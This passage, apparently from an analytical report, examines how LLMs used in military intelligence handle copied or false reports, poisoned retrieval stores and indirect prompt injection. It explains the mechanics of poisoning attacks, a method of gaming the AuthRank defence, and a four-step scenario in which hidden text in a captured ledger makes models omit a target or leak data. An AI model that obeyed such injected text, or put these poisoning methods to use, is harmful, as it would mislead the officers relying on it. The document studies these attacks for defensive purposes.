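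Copying of this kind is common in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019. This is a minimum, since many copies lay outside the sample. Their software compares short runs of words. It detected 92% of copies edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, but when they had three LLMs reword 200 articles, it detected none of the rewrites. A headquarters that has an LLM rewrite incoming reports in a standard format may therefore destroy the textual evidence that two of them share an origin.

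The same mistake can occur inside a single chain of software. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) examines LLMs that help analysts take apart malicious programs. Different tools can show the model the same observation in different forms, and the model may count the repetitions as corroboration. The paper proposes recording the origin of each item and counting each origin once. In the building example, an object label, an image caption and a line in a daily report may all come from one drone picture.

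### Do language models count copies as confirmation?

Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people. They showed four models each claim in one or more news reports from invented outlets and asked whether the claim was true. In some versions, they added a note that all the reports came from a single story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

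| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings | Three copies with the note | Three rewordings with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 57% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 36% |

Without any report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they could judge the claims only by the reports. The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note, though ten copies persuaded them less than three did. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note well when the copies were identical, but it still accepted about a third of the false claims when the wording differed, as it would if an LLM had rewritten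 the copies.

These are civilian laboratory results on models that are small or more than a year old. Shao and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 2,976 artificial cases. In each case, two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability and compare it with the model's answer.

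They also tested a common remedy, telling the models to count each source only once. When reports from the same source erred independently, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. Their average squared error rose by 0.044, almost exactly the increase that the rule itself causes in those cases, so their answers without the instruction must have been close to perfect. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies.

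The best current models can therefore weigh dependent reports correctly when somebody tells them how the reports depend on each other. A headquarters rarely knows this about reports from an enemy's town. For these models, missing information about each report's history is probably a more serious problem than a lack of skill at combining evidence.

Even a good record of which reports are copies does not stop every lie. Metales and colleagues also inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the models only one report from each detected group of copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, and to 34% when an LLM had reworded the copies and added invented details. The researchers describe lies coordinated by sources that don't copy each other as an open problem. Patton's fictitious army was a lie of this kind, since a dummy landing craft and a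 double agent's message have no text in common.

Invented precise figures could make a false report more persuasive to a model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on claims from competing sources. Adding a valid method and statistics to a claim turned the weakest source into the dominant one, and adding mathematically impossible statistics had nearly the same effect. When asked to review a claim with impossible statistics by itself, the models could often identify the specific flaw, though less reliably in some subjects than in others. They did not use this ability when weighing sources.

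*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already consider plausible. Deception planners have long relied on the same weakness in people. The Germans already thought Calais a likely landing place when the Allies invented an army to threaten it. According to the same paper, agents that share a model, a document store or a tool provide less independent information than one would expect from their number. If Thunderforge's agents all read the same false report about the building, their agreement adds little evidence that the report is true.

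### Contradictory intelligence in WARBENCH

Most of these experiments use invented people or abstract facts. The closest public test of false reports in military planning is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026). It had nine models draft a course of action for each of 136 scenarios, which were built from conflicts since 1945 with the names of countries and places removed. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small ones that run on a laptop.

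The researchers simulated contradictory intelligence by replacing 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a scenario's tactical facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. In a separate test, they deleted sentences in the same proportions. A score from 0 to 1 for decision quality combines points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting friendly troops.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 on the original scenarios, 0.74 with 40% of the sentences deleted, and 0.48 with 40% of the facts replaced. Llama 3.2, the weakest, had already failed at the task on the original scenarios with a score of 0.17, which fell to 0.06 with 40% of the facts replaced. Li and colleagues report that models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious.

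The fall from 0.84 to 0.48 is large, but it reflects lost information as well as the model's acceptance of false reports, because each false report replaced a true fact. If the only sentence that placed the enemy's artillery north of the river now places it to the south, a human planner would also choose the wrong target. In the deletion test, losing 40% of the sentences lowered Opus's score by 0.10, while replacing 40% of the facts lowered it by 0.36, so false information probably did harm beyond the loss of true information. Subtracting one result from the other gives only a rough estimate of that extra harm, because sentences and facts are different units. A cleaner test would keep every true fact in the scenario and add false reports next to them.

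The scoring is another weakness. The three language models that served as judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the models tested. If they favoured their own answers, this would distort the ranking more than the drop in any one model's score, because the same judges scored both conditions. More seriously, the rubric gives no points for noticing that reports conflict or for asking for another drone flight. A model that correctly refused to attack the building until somebody had checked it might have scored badly. The published comparison of the judges with human experts covers 27 scenarios and concerns violations of the law of war, not the quality of plans made from false reports.

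The researchers also used an LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to resolve conflicting historical accounts when they built the scenarios, before human experts reviewed them. Some of the "true" facts may therefore rest partly on the kind of judgement that the benchmark tests.

In WARBENCH, the leading models of early 2026 planned much worse when false reports replaced a large part of their intelligence, and they often did not point out the contradictions. The paper does not show how much one false report among many true ones would change a plan, though a headquarters is more likely to face that situation. The researchers also did not give human staff officers the same altered scenarios.

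### Machine-written fakes and honest mistakes

Researchers have studied false reports for longer in cyber threat intelligence, but all of that evidence is civilian. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues used GPT-2, an early ancestor of today's LLMs, to write fake threat reports. Professional threat hunters were as likely to believe the fake reports as the genuine ones. According to the survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, the researchers then used the fakes to poison software that extracts facts from such reports.

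The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that good writing had stopped being a sign of a genuine report as early as GPT-2, which wrote far worse prose than any current model. Ranade and colleagues tested people and a fact-extraction program, so their study does not estimate how often a modern LLM would take such a fake as true.

Early defences judged the source. The survey describes a classifier, trained on 1,206 Reddit posts, that used features of the post and its author to decide whether the post was fit for use. *AuthRank* (2025) applies a similar idea to collections that an LLM searches. Such scores correspond to the letter in a NATO grade, which rates the source's reliability, and fail when an honest, reputable source has been fooled. Janku, Xiao and Caris, in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, instead propose using LLMs to check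 whether the reported threat is authentic, which is closer to the number in the grade, which rates the information's credibility.

LLMs also make errors with honest reports. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, deliberately left attackers out of their study. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 real reports, averaging 3,009 words, and asked for the hacking group, when its campaign started, the software flaws it exploited and how it gained access. Earlier studies with better results had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs.

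Without examples to learn from, the models identified the right group in 87 to 89% of cases but the right campaign, defined as a group and a start date, in only 72 to 77%. They missed at least 10% of the exploited flaws. Full reports also mention other groups and older attacks, which the models confused with the incident in question. Examples helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Further training often made the results worse, and cut GPT-4o's campaign score from 72% to 58%.

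Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent and overconfident. Over ten identical runs, scores varied by at most two percentage points when the models extracted facts from a report, and by up to six when they answered from memory. The gap between confidence and accuracy is more worrying. For campaigns, GPT-4o's gap averaged 25 percentage points, and further training increased it to 48. This measure does not show whether the confidence was too high or too low, so by itself it does not prove overconfidence. But a staff that used the model's confidence to decide which findings to check would often have checked the wrong ones.

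All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of current systems. The study's more lasting point is that an experiment on deception has to measure how often the model is wrong about honest reports. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the enemy mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

### Sources that disagree, and false flags

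In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), a study led from Binghamton University, Meng, Tang and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks. They tested general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and models specialised in cybersecurity, and sorted the failures by cause. Human annotators defined the categories, a panel of four LLMs did most of the sorting, and people checked the cases on which the panel disagreed or changed its answer.

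"Contradictory knowledge" was a factor in 35.9% of cases with the general-purpose models and 26.4% with the specialised ones. The largest subgroup was reports that conflict about the attack itself, at 25.4% and 18.8%. Another subgroup was old advice that contradicts newer evidence. These are percentages of the whole dataset, not of failures, and one case can have several causes. The category also includes problems that no enemy caused, such as two companies using different names for the same malware.

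The models were better at judging sources than at recognising deception. On scoring the reliability of sources, GPT-5 reached 0.912 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, which means it would rank a reliable source above an unreliable one about 91% of the time. The best specialised model reached 0.738. On detecting false flags, which are clues planted to blame somebody else, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.679 and the specialised models scored between 0.286 and 0.582. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. The two scales can't be compared exactly, but an F1 score of 0.679 still means many errors. False flags are also harder in principle, because the model has to doubt evidence that may come from a reliable source.

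Meng and colleagues reduced some of these failures by grouping the retrieved passages by source or by claim before the model read them, and by instructing the model to state who disagreed with whom. With both measures, the rate of failures involving conflicting reports fell from 25.4% to 4.2% for the general-purpose models. Grouping alone reduced it to 6.8%, and the instructions alone to 14.6%. Giving the model better information about the sources helped, as it did in the experiments on copied news.

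One defense tested against false flags is a consistency check. Software changes details that should not affect the conclusion, such as the date or the victim's industry, and tests whether the model still blames the same group. This raised GPT-5's score by 0.088. The check exposes conclusions that rest on irrelevant details. But a good forger plants evidence that ought to matter, and a model that relies on it will pass the check by giving the same wrong answer every time.

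In one real example, the malware Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony. Display screens and Wi-Fi failed, visitors could not print tickets, and the lifts stopped at one ski resort. Security companies soon found clues in the code that suggested different origins. Cisco's Talos team saw similarities to NotPetya, an earlier destructive program, and the Israeli company Intezer saw links to Chinese groups. Others noticed similarities to the tools of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) declined to name a culprit and suggested that such a mixture of clues might itself be a false flag.

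Then the Russian security company Kaspersky found what looked like proof that Lazarus was responsible. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes the company's evidence, which came from the "Rich header", a block of data in a program file that records which development tools built it. Kaspersky's similarity software reported a 100% match with known Lazarus components and no match with any other file in its collection, so the likelihood ratio in favour of Lazarus seemed very large.

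Some of Kaspersky's researchers still doubted that Lazarus was responsible because other facts did not fit. Lazarus protected its tools with passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". North Korea also had little reason to sabotage the ceremony, which Kim Jong-un's sister attended. The researchers compared the header with the program by hand and found that it described tools that had not produced this code. In a second article on Securelist, they concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus file. If a forger can copy a fingerprint, a perfect match is likely whether or not Lazarus wrote the malware, so the likelihood ratio shrinks towards 1.

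*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2020) announced that an American grand jury had indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in October 2020 for Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the indictment describes code written to look like the work of Lazarus. No court has tested these accusations at trial. *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (Axios, 2018), published when the culprit was still uncertain, noted that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to sanctions or war.

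The Olympic Destroyer investigation involved no LLM. If a headquarters had linked the hackers in the two-storey building to such an attack, its decision-support system would probably have received the similarity software's result as one line of text reporting a 100% match with Lazarus. The source would have deserved a high grade, and the line would have accurately reported what the software found. As with the false ship tracks, the evidence of forgery would have remained in the original data and not reached the system.

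## Planted documents in the search step

A false report in the document store has no effect unless the search step selects it. Suppose the headquarters asks which government employs the hackers in the two-storey building, and its store holds tens of thousands of passages about hacking groups. The LLM might read only five of them. To change the answer, the enemy has to get false passages into those five.

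RAG software picks the passages whose lists of numbers, or vectors, are closest to the question's. A program called an encoder produces the vectors. The measure of closeness, the similarity score, is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. A score near 1 means that the question and the passage deal with much the same thing. The passages with the highest scores go into the prompt:

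C(q) = the k passages d in the store D with the highest sim(q, d)

Many experiments set k to 5. Nothing in either formula depends on whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

If the enemy adds a set of planted passages P, the software chooses from D and P together. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) splits the attacker's task into two conditions. A planted passage must be among the k retrieved ones (the retrieval condition), and the LLM must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). A text can meet one condition and fail the other. In the paper's civilian laboratory tests, texts that merely repeated the question filled every place in the prompt but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False passages with nothing added to attract the search filled about half the places on one set of questions and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time.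 On a second set, they filled 99% of the places and produced it every time. An ordinary false article that keeps to its subject may therefore be enough for an attack to succeed.

### A known group and a new one

Suppose first that the hackers belong to a well-known group. The store holds dozens of genuine reports on the group, and their six highest similarity scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81. The enemy plants five false reports, which score 0.89, 0.87, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80. Now suppose that the group is new. The enemy plants the same five reports, but the store holds only two genuine ones, which score 0.90 and 0.88. Reports on other groups all score below 0.80.

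| Place in the prompt | Well-known group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genuine (0.90) | Genuine (0.90) |
| 2 | Planted (0.89) | Planted (0.89) |
| 3 | Genuine (0.88) | Genuine (0.88) |
| 4 | Planted (0.87) | Planted (0.87) |
| 5 | Genuine (0.86) | Planted (0.84) |

The enemy did the same work in both cases, but the false reports are a minority in the first and a majority in the second. Raising k to 10 helps only with the well-known group, where the prompt would then contain six genuine reports and four planted ones. For the new group, it would contain two genuine reports, all five planted ones, and three about somebody else. If only g genuine passages deal with a question and g is smaller than k, the enemy can fill k − g places without outscoring any of them.

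The search step is most vulnerable to planted documents on subjects about which staffs have few reports, such as a unit that arrived last night, and these are often the subjects on which staffs most need intelligence.

The scores in the example are invented, but real planted texts can crowd out genuine reports on familiar subjects too. In a test of *AuthRank*, the CTI defence that scores sources, researchers planted ten passages about Cozy Bear, a much-studied Russian hacking group. The search returned only one genuine article.

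### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues inserted five false passages for each of 100 questions into a store of 2.7 million passages. The system retrieved five passages per question. The attacker could not see the store, the encoder or the LLM. GPT-4 wrote the false passages, usually within a few attempts. They made up 96% of the passages retrieved into the prompt. GPT-4 was also the model under attack, and it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack succeeded about as often in a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, because a planted passage only has to rank above the few best matches, however many other passages the store holds.

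All the models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, so the 97% success rate describes older models. The set-up also favoured the attacker, who could plant as many texts as the system retrieved. Success fell when k, the number of passages retrieved, rose above five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer, and proposes an attack that needs fewer planted texts.

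*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested newer models with a single planted document of at most 100 words and k = 5. It used three sets of 100 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the range of success rates across the three sets for two kinds of planted text. One states the false answer, as in PoisonedRAG, and the other presents it as a recent correction to older sources.

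| Model | Plain false claim | False "update" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61–73% | 70–85% |
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% |

The plain claim misled GPT-5.5 less often than it misled the small Mistral model, but the false update misled GPT-5.5 more often than the older GPT-4o. False updates are the more worrying of the two for a headquarters, because intelligence consists largely of updates and a system that rejected every report of a change would miss the real ones.

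The plain claim's success may be consistent with the 2025 finding about majorities. The other four passages may have been on the right subject without containing the answer, in which case a single planted text still outnumbered the passages with the correct answer.

These rates are probably too high, because the test counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appears in the response, even if the response rejects it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured the difference with Llama 3 8B, a small model. With one planted passage, 60 of 100 responses contained the false claim, but a second model used as a judge found that only 35 endorsed it and gave no clear verdict on 9 more.

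Some defences work well on such questions. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, having the model compare the retrieved passages with what it already knows cut the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to 12% or less. But the test questions were about general knowledge, such as the number of episodes in a television series. If a hacking group is too new for the model to have learned about it in training, the model has no knowledge of the group to compare with the passages.

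Telling the model to be sceptical of its sources gave mixed results. Sceptical instructions reduced the false update's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 80–91% to 16–37%. When Dahal and Xiong gave Llama 3 8B a warning about unreliable evidence, its endorsement of false claims rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. The two tests used different wording as well as different models, so a staff would have to test the instruction on the model it uses.

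Automatic detectors face the same problem as in the example with the two groups. One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested looked for signs of planted text in the similarity scores. It caught 59 of 60 responses containing the false claim when one of the five passages was planted, and none when all five were. Such a detector can flag an odd passage among normal ones, but when every passage is planted, none looks odd. Even when a defence blocks the false answer, the user may get a refusal or a different error instead of the right answer.

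### When nothing contradicts the lie

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) directly compared old and new threats in civilian cybersecurity. They studied agents that search public write-ups for guidance as they look for ways to exploit software flaws. For each of 11 real flaws, they wrote one false article, claiming for example that a built-in protection made the flaw harmless. Each article took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

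Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-documented flaws. It adopted the false claims about seven of the eight flaws that became public after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in the database software Redis. The older Claude Opus 4 had accepted that claim, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about how Redis works to reject it.

Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the model has evidence to check a claim against. It can check some claims against material in front of it, such as source code, and others against what it learned in training. When it had neither, the models nearly always accepted the article's claim. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted the false claim in all nine tasks where the planted article was the only source on the subject, a situation the researchers call an information monopoly. Better training extends a model's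 knowledge, as the Redis case shows, but it can't supply facts about events that happen after training.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The false claims about the new flaws concerned how the software behaves while running, which nobody could check from the description of the flaw, so they differed from the claims about older flaws in kind as well as age. The researchers also assigned claims to levels partly by which ones the models had adopted, so the levels describe the results better than they predict new ones.

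Their tests of remedies support the explanation, however. When they told the agent to separate what it could verify from what it could not, adoption fell from 100% to about zero in five tasks where the agent had source code to fall back on. Searching for more sources also helped, but only if an honest source existed. A wider search for information on a hacking group that appeared yesterday may return only more of the enemy's articles.

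### How one document steers an agent

An agent runs several searches, which gives a planted document several chances to appear. If each search has a 10% chance of returning one, an agent that makes six searches has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of retrieving at least one. This assumes the searches are independent, but in practice an agent uses what it has read to decide what to look for next. If its first search about the building returns the false story of the visiting general, it may go on to look up the general's name, escort and usual quarters. An enemy who expected those searches could have planted a document for each.

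*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on an open-source research agent running OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The agent searches once, writes a list of subquestions, searches for each one and combines the results into a report. The researchers recorded the lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then repeated the later searches with each kind of list, varying how many planted documents those searches could find. The figures are the shares of the report's claims that matched the planted ones, with extra weight, set by the researchers, for claims that explain or frame the subject.

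| Subquestions come from | Later searches can find one planted document | Later searches can find five |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Increasing the number of planted documents from one to five made no difference when the agent worked from the less distorted list of questions. With the more distorted list, even one planted document did more damage than five did with the less distorted list. A filter that checks each retrieved document separately does not correct the list of questions.

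More rounds of research changed the form of the contamination but did not steadily increase it. In runs with few rounds, the planted story appeared as an openly slanted view of the subject, while in longer runs the agent worked it into the report as ordinary facts, which an officer would find harder to notice.

In a test on ten questions, reminding the agent of the original question whenever it chose new subquestions reduced contamination from 38.5% to 18.3%. The reports also scored higher for quality. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could respond by writing documents that stay close to the original question.

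Newer agents still stop searching too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks that can be answered correctly only by combining several records, such as finding the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and also delivered every March shipment on time. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright. They left every true record in place, whereas WARBENCH replaced true facts with false ones. Accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4, and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

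Agents that adopted the false answer had tended to search less and see fewer of the true records. General instructions to verify the answer reduced the damage but did not remove it. The tasks are civilian and artificial, but they resemble the question about the building in one respect. The staff has to infer what the building is from vehicles, signals and habits because no genuine report identifies it, while an adversary can simply write "command post" in a planted report.

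People may handle planted documents better than language models do. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested both on an artificial internet of about 15,000 articles, with one false article placed at the top of the first search results. The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65% to 18%. GPT-5 hardly looked further despite the contradiction, averaging 6.6 searches and page visits per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article. Human volunteers using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The human sample was small and came from only one of the four artificial worlds, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

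Researchers disagree about how much the number of planted documents matters. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), one misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%, while adding more documents or ranking them higher in the search results made little further difference. Pan and colleagues may have reached a different result because the two teams measured different things. One document can be enough to plant a single conclusion, but a story that runs through a whole report needs several documents to support its parts. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position in the search results, so their experiment can't show whether a lower position would have done less harm.

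### AuthRank

AuthRank, developed at the University of Texas at Austin, is a defense against planted documents in cyber threat intelligence. It gives each document an authority score based on its support from other documents. Its developers argue that judging a report by its content is unreliable in this field, because new threats are hard to verify and forgers can copy the style of genuine reports.

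Academic papers cite each other, but threat reports often do not, so the software infers the citations. An LLM compares pairs of similar documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. This rating becomes the weight of a citation from the later document to the earlier. The software then applies PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them:

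A(i) = (1 − β) ÷ n + β × the sum, over all documents j that cite i, of A(j) × (weight of j's citation of i ÷ total weight of j's citations)

A(i) is the authority of document i, n is the number of documents, and β is 0.85. Every document starts with the same small amount of authority and passes most of its authority on to the documents it cites. A citation from an authoritative document therefore adds more authority than one from an unknown blog.

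Once a document passes a set age, the software lowers its score by one percentage point per month so that old reports do not dominate. It also adds the authors' credibility, which is the average score of their earlier work, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

The search step then retrieves 2k passages by similarity, twice as many as it needs, and keeps the k with the highest authority scores. Ranking by similarity first prevents a high-authority but irrelevant document from displacing a relevant one. The LLM also receives the scores, with instructions to take them into account.

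On a standard set of general questions with one to five planted documents each, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases. That dataset has no dates or authors, so the result says nothing about the two adjustments. The CTI test was much smaller, with about 300 excerpts and five questions, each with ten planted passages:

| Question about | False answer planted | Top authority score, genuine | Top authority score, planted | Result |
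|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's country | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| Fancy Bear's nature | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus's targets | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | Corporate security testers | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| The term "Scattered Spider" | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

In the fourth case, all the retrieved passages were planted, and the second pass could not recover a genuine report that the first had left out. But the low scores led the LLM to decline to answer, which is much better than a confident error. All five questions concern well-known groups, though, and Wikipedia was the top source for two of the questions. The developers do not report what the LLM would have answered without AuthRank, and a modern model may have already learned in training that Cozy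 Bear is Russian.

A separate trial came closer to the new-threat problem, using an imagined attacker who publishes a blog post calling an internet address harmless before using it in an attack. The system repeated the claim without AuthRank, but replied that it had no reliable information when AuthRank was used. The trial covered only one invented address, which is hardly enough to estimate how often this would work.

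The developers assumed that the attacker does not know about AuthRank. An attacker who did could publish a false report and then nine more that each continue its story. If each of the nine cites only the first report and no document cites them, the first report gets 1 + 0.85 × 9 = 8.65 times the authority of an uncited document, before the adjustments. Because the citations are inferred, the planted texts need no links to each other and only have to discuss the same thing. Some of their citations would probably go to genuine documents and weaken the effect. The developers name such "authority farming" as a problem for future work.

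An honest first warning about a new group has no citations on the day it appears, because only later documents can cite it. The age adjustment helps very little, because a report one year past the limit still keeps 88% of its score. The warning gets some credit if its author is known, but none if it comes from a new informant or an unknown researcher. The developers did not measure how often AuthRank pushes such reports out of the prompt.

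## Instructions hidden in intelligence documents

A planted document can also contain text meant for the software that processes it, such as a request to leave something out of a summary. If a model follows that text as an instruction, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to type anything into the headquarters' system, because an officer brings the text in by asking the model to analyse the document.

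Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of such attacks. They classified the attacks using principles from computer security, then demonstrated some on applications they had built and on real products such as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

A false report mainly misleads a model about the report's own subject, while an injected instruction can change how the model treats everything else in the prompt, including true reports from reliable sources.

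### Why a model follows text it should only analyse

In ordinary software, programmers can keep commands and data apart. A database, for example, can receive a search command separately from the name to search for. If somebody enters a name that looks like a command, the database still treats it as a name.

An LLM receives the developer's standing instructions, the officer's question and the retrieved documents as a single sequence, called the prompt. Special markers show where each part begins, but they belong to the same sequence. The model is trained to follow text in some parts and not in others. It usually does so, but nothing in the program enforces this.

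Developers can't protect against hidden instructions by training models to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want the model to follow one. For example, an officer may ask for a report in the format of an attached template. The model should then follow the template's instructions but ignore any hidden in a captured file. Telling them apart requires information about who wrote each text and what the officer wants, which the wording may not reveal.

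Intelligence work adds a further difficulty because much captured material consists of orders. A model that summarises an enemy battalion's orders has to report dozens of commands without acting on any of them.

### From a captured file to a recommendation

Suppose the enemy brigade really does use the two-storey building as a command post and wants to hide it. Its soldiers abandon a laptop that holds a genuine supply ledger. Among the entries, somebody has inserted a passage asking any software that processes the ledger to leave the building out of its results. The passage could then travel through the headquarters in four steps:

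1. **Conversion.** Software extracts the text from the file. Attackers can hide a passage from human readers with white or tiny letters, as Defense News explains. Extraction usually discards colour and size, so the hidden passage ends up looking like the rest of the ledger.
2. **Translation.** A model translates the ledger. It may follow the passage and drop the lines about the building. It may also translate the passage accurately, which delivers the request to the next model in English.
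3. **Summary.** Another model condenses the translation together with the informant's report and the drone detections. If it follows the request, the building disappears from the summary, along with what the other sources reported about it.
4. **Recommendation.** The planning model receives the summary and proposes courses of action that don't mention the building. A filter that looks for hidden instructions at this point will find none, because only their effect is left.

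The attack can fail at any of these steps. The model may ignore the passage or point it out to the officer. If the headquarters searches a document store, the ledger must first rank high enough in the results to be included in the prompt. No public experiment appears to have followed an injected passage through a whole military process like this one, so the chance of the attack succeeding at all four steps is unknown.

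The missing building is an example of a biased summary. Biasing a summary requires no special access, since the model only has to write text, as it normally does. The bias is also hard to notice, because a summary with one omission looks like any other summary.

Injection can also leak information if the model can access both secrets and a route to the outside. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that an attacker could use the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to extract data this way without the user doing anything. Even on an air-gapped network, a model could put secret material into a summary that the headquarters then shares with an ally.

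The remaining danger is that the agent uses its tools in ways its operators don't want. An agent that can delete records, send messages or assign drones might do so because an adversary hid instructions in the ledger. The damage depends on which tools the agent can use and whether a person must approve each action.

### Warnings from officers and a paper on coalitions

In November 2025, Defense News reported warnings from current and former officers that adversaries would use injection to make military chatbots steal files, distort public opinion or otherwise act against their users. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, compared a manipulated assistant to "having a spy in your ranks". Caspi believes that nobody can fully prevent injection and that organisations should limit what an assistant can access.

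Evidence from non-military systems supports some of this. Caspi co-founded the company Legit Security, which had found an injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard described a September exercise in which an AI attacker "absolutely defeated" human defenders, even though they could watch its traffic. That attacker scanned networks and created false user accounts, so the exercise did not test how a military assistant handles a hostile document.

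Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, said his company had stopped every attack on it. The company makes Ask Sage, which the Army uses to access commercial models. Chaillan and Caspi both have products to sell, and the article gives no test results for Ask Sage. The article also states that LLMs cannot distinguish malicious instructions from trusted ones. By late 2026 that claim was too strong, because the best models rejected nearly all known attacks in some tests.

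Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, considered an alliance that trains a shared model without pooling its secret documents. In this method, called federated learning, each country trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers, which the alliance combines. The paper describes four threats:

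- A hostile participant questions the shared model repeatedly until it reveals secrets, such as missile locations.
- A member benefits from the model but withholds its own data.
- A member submits changes that create errors about a particular theatre or type of equipment.
- A member adds false statements to the training data.

Lee and colleagues tested neither these threats nor their proposed defences, which include having LLMs attack and defend each other in wargames under expert supervision and having other LLMs monitor the deployed system. They also use "prompt injection" loosely. Withholding data is not an injection, adding false training data is data poisoning, and the attacker who questions the model is a user typing into it. None of the scenarios depends on a captured document that contains instructions. The paper is more useful as a reminder that an ally with access to the shared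 model can be the attacker.

### Success rates in 2026

Published success rates for injection range from below 0.1% to above 90%. Much of the difference comes from how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacks adapt to the target. Researchers replay existing attacks in a fixed test, while in an adaptive test the attacker uses the results to revise the text.

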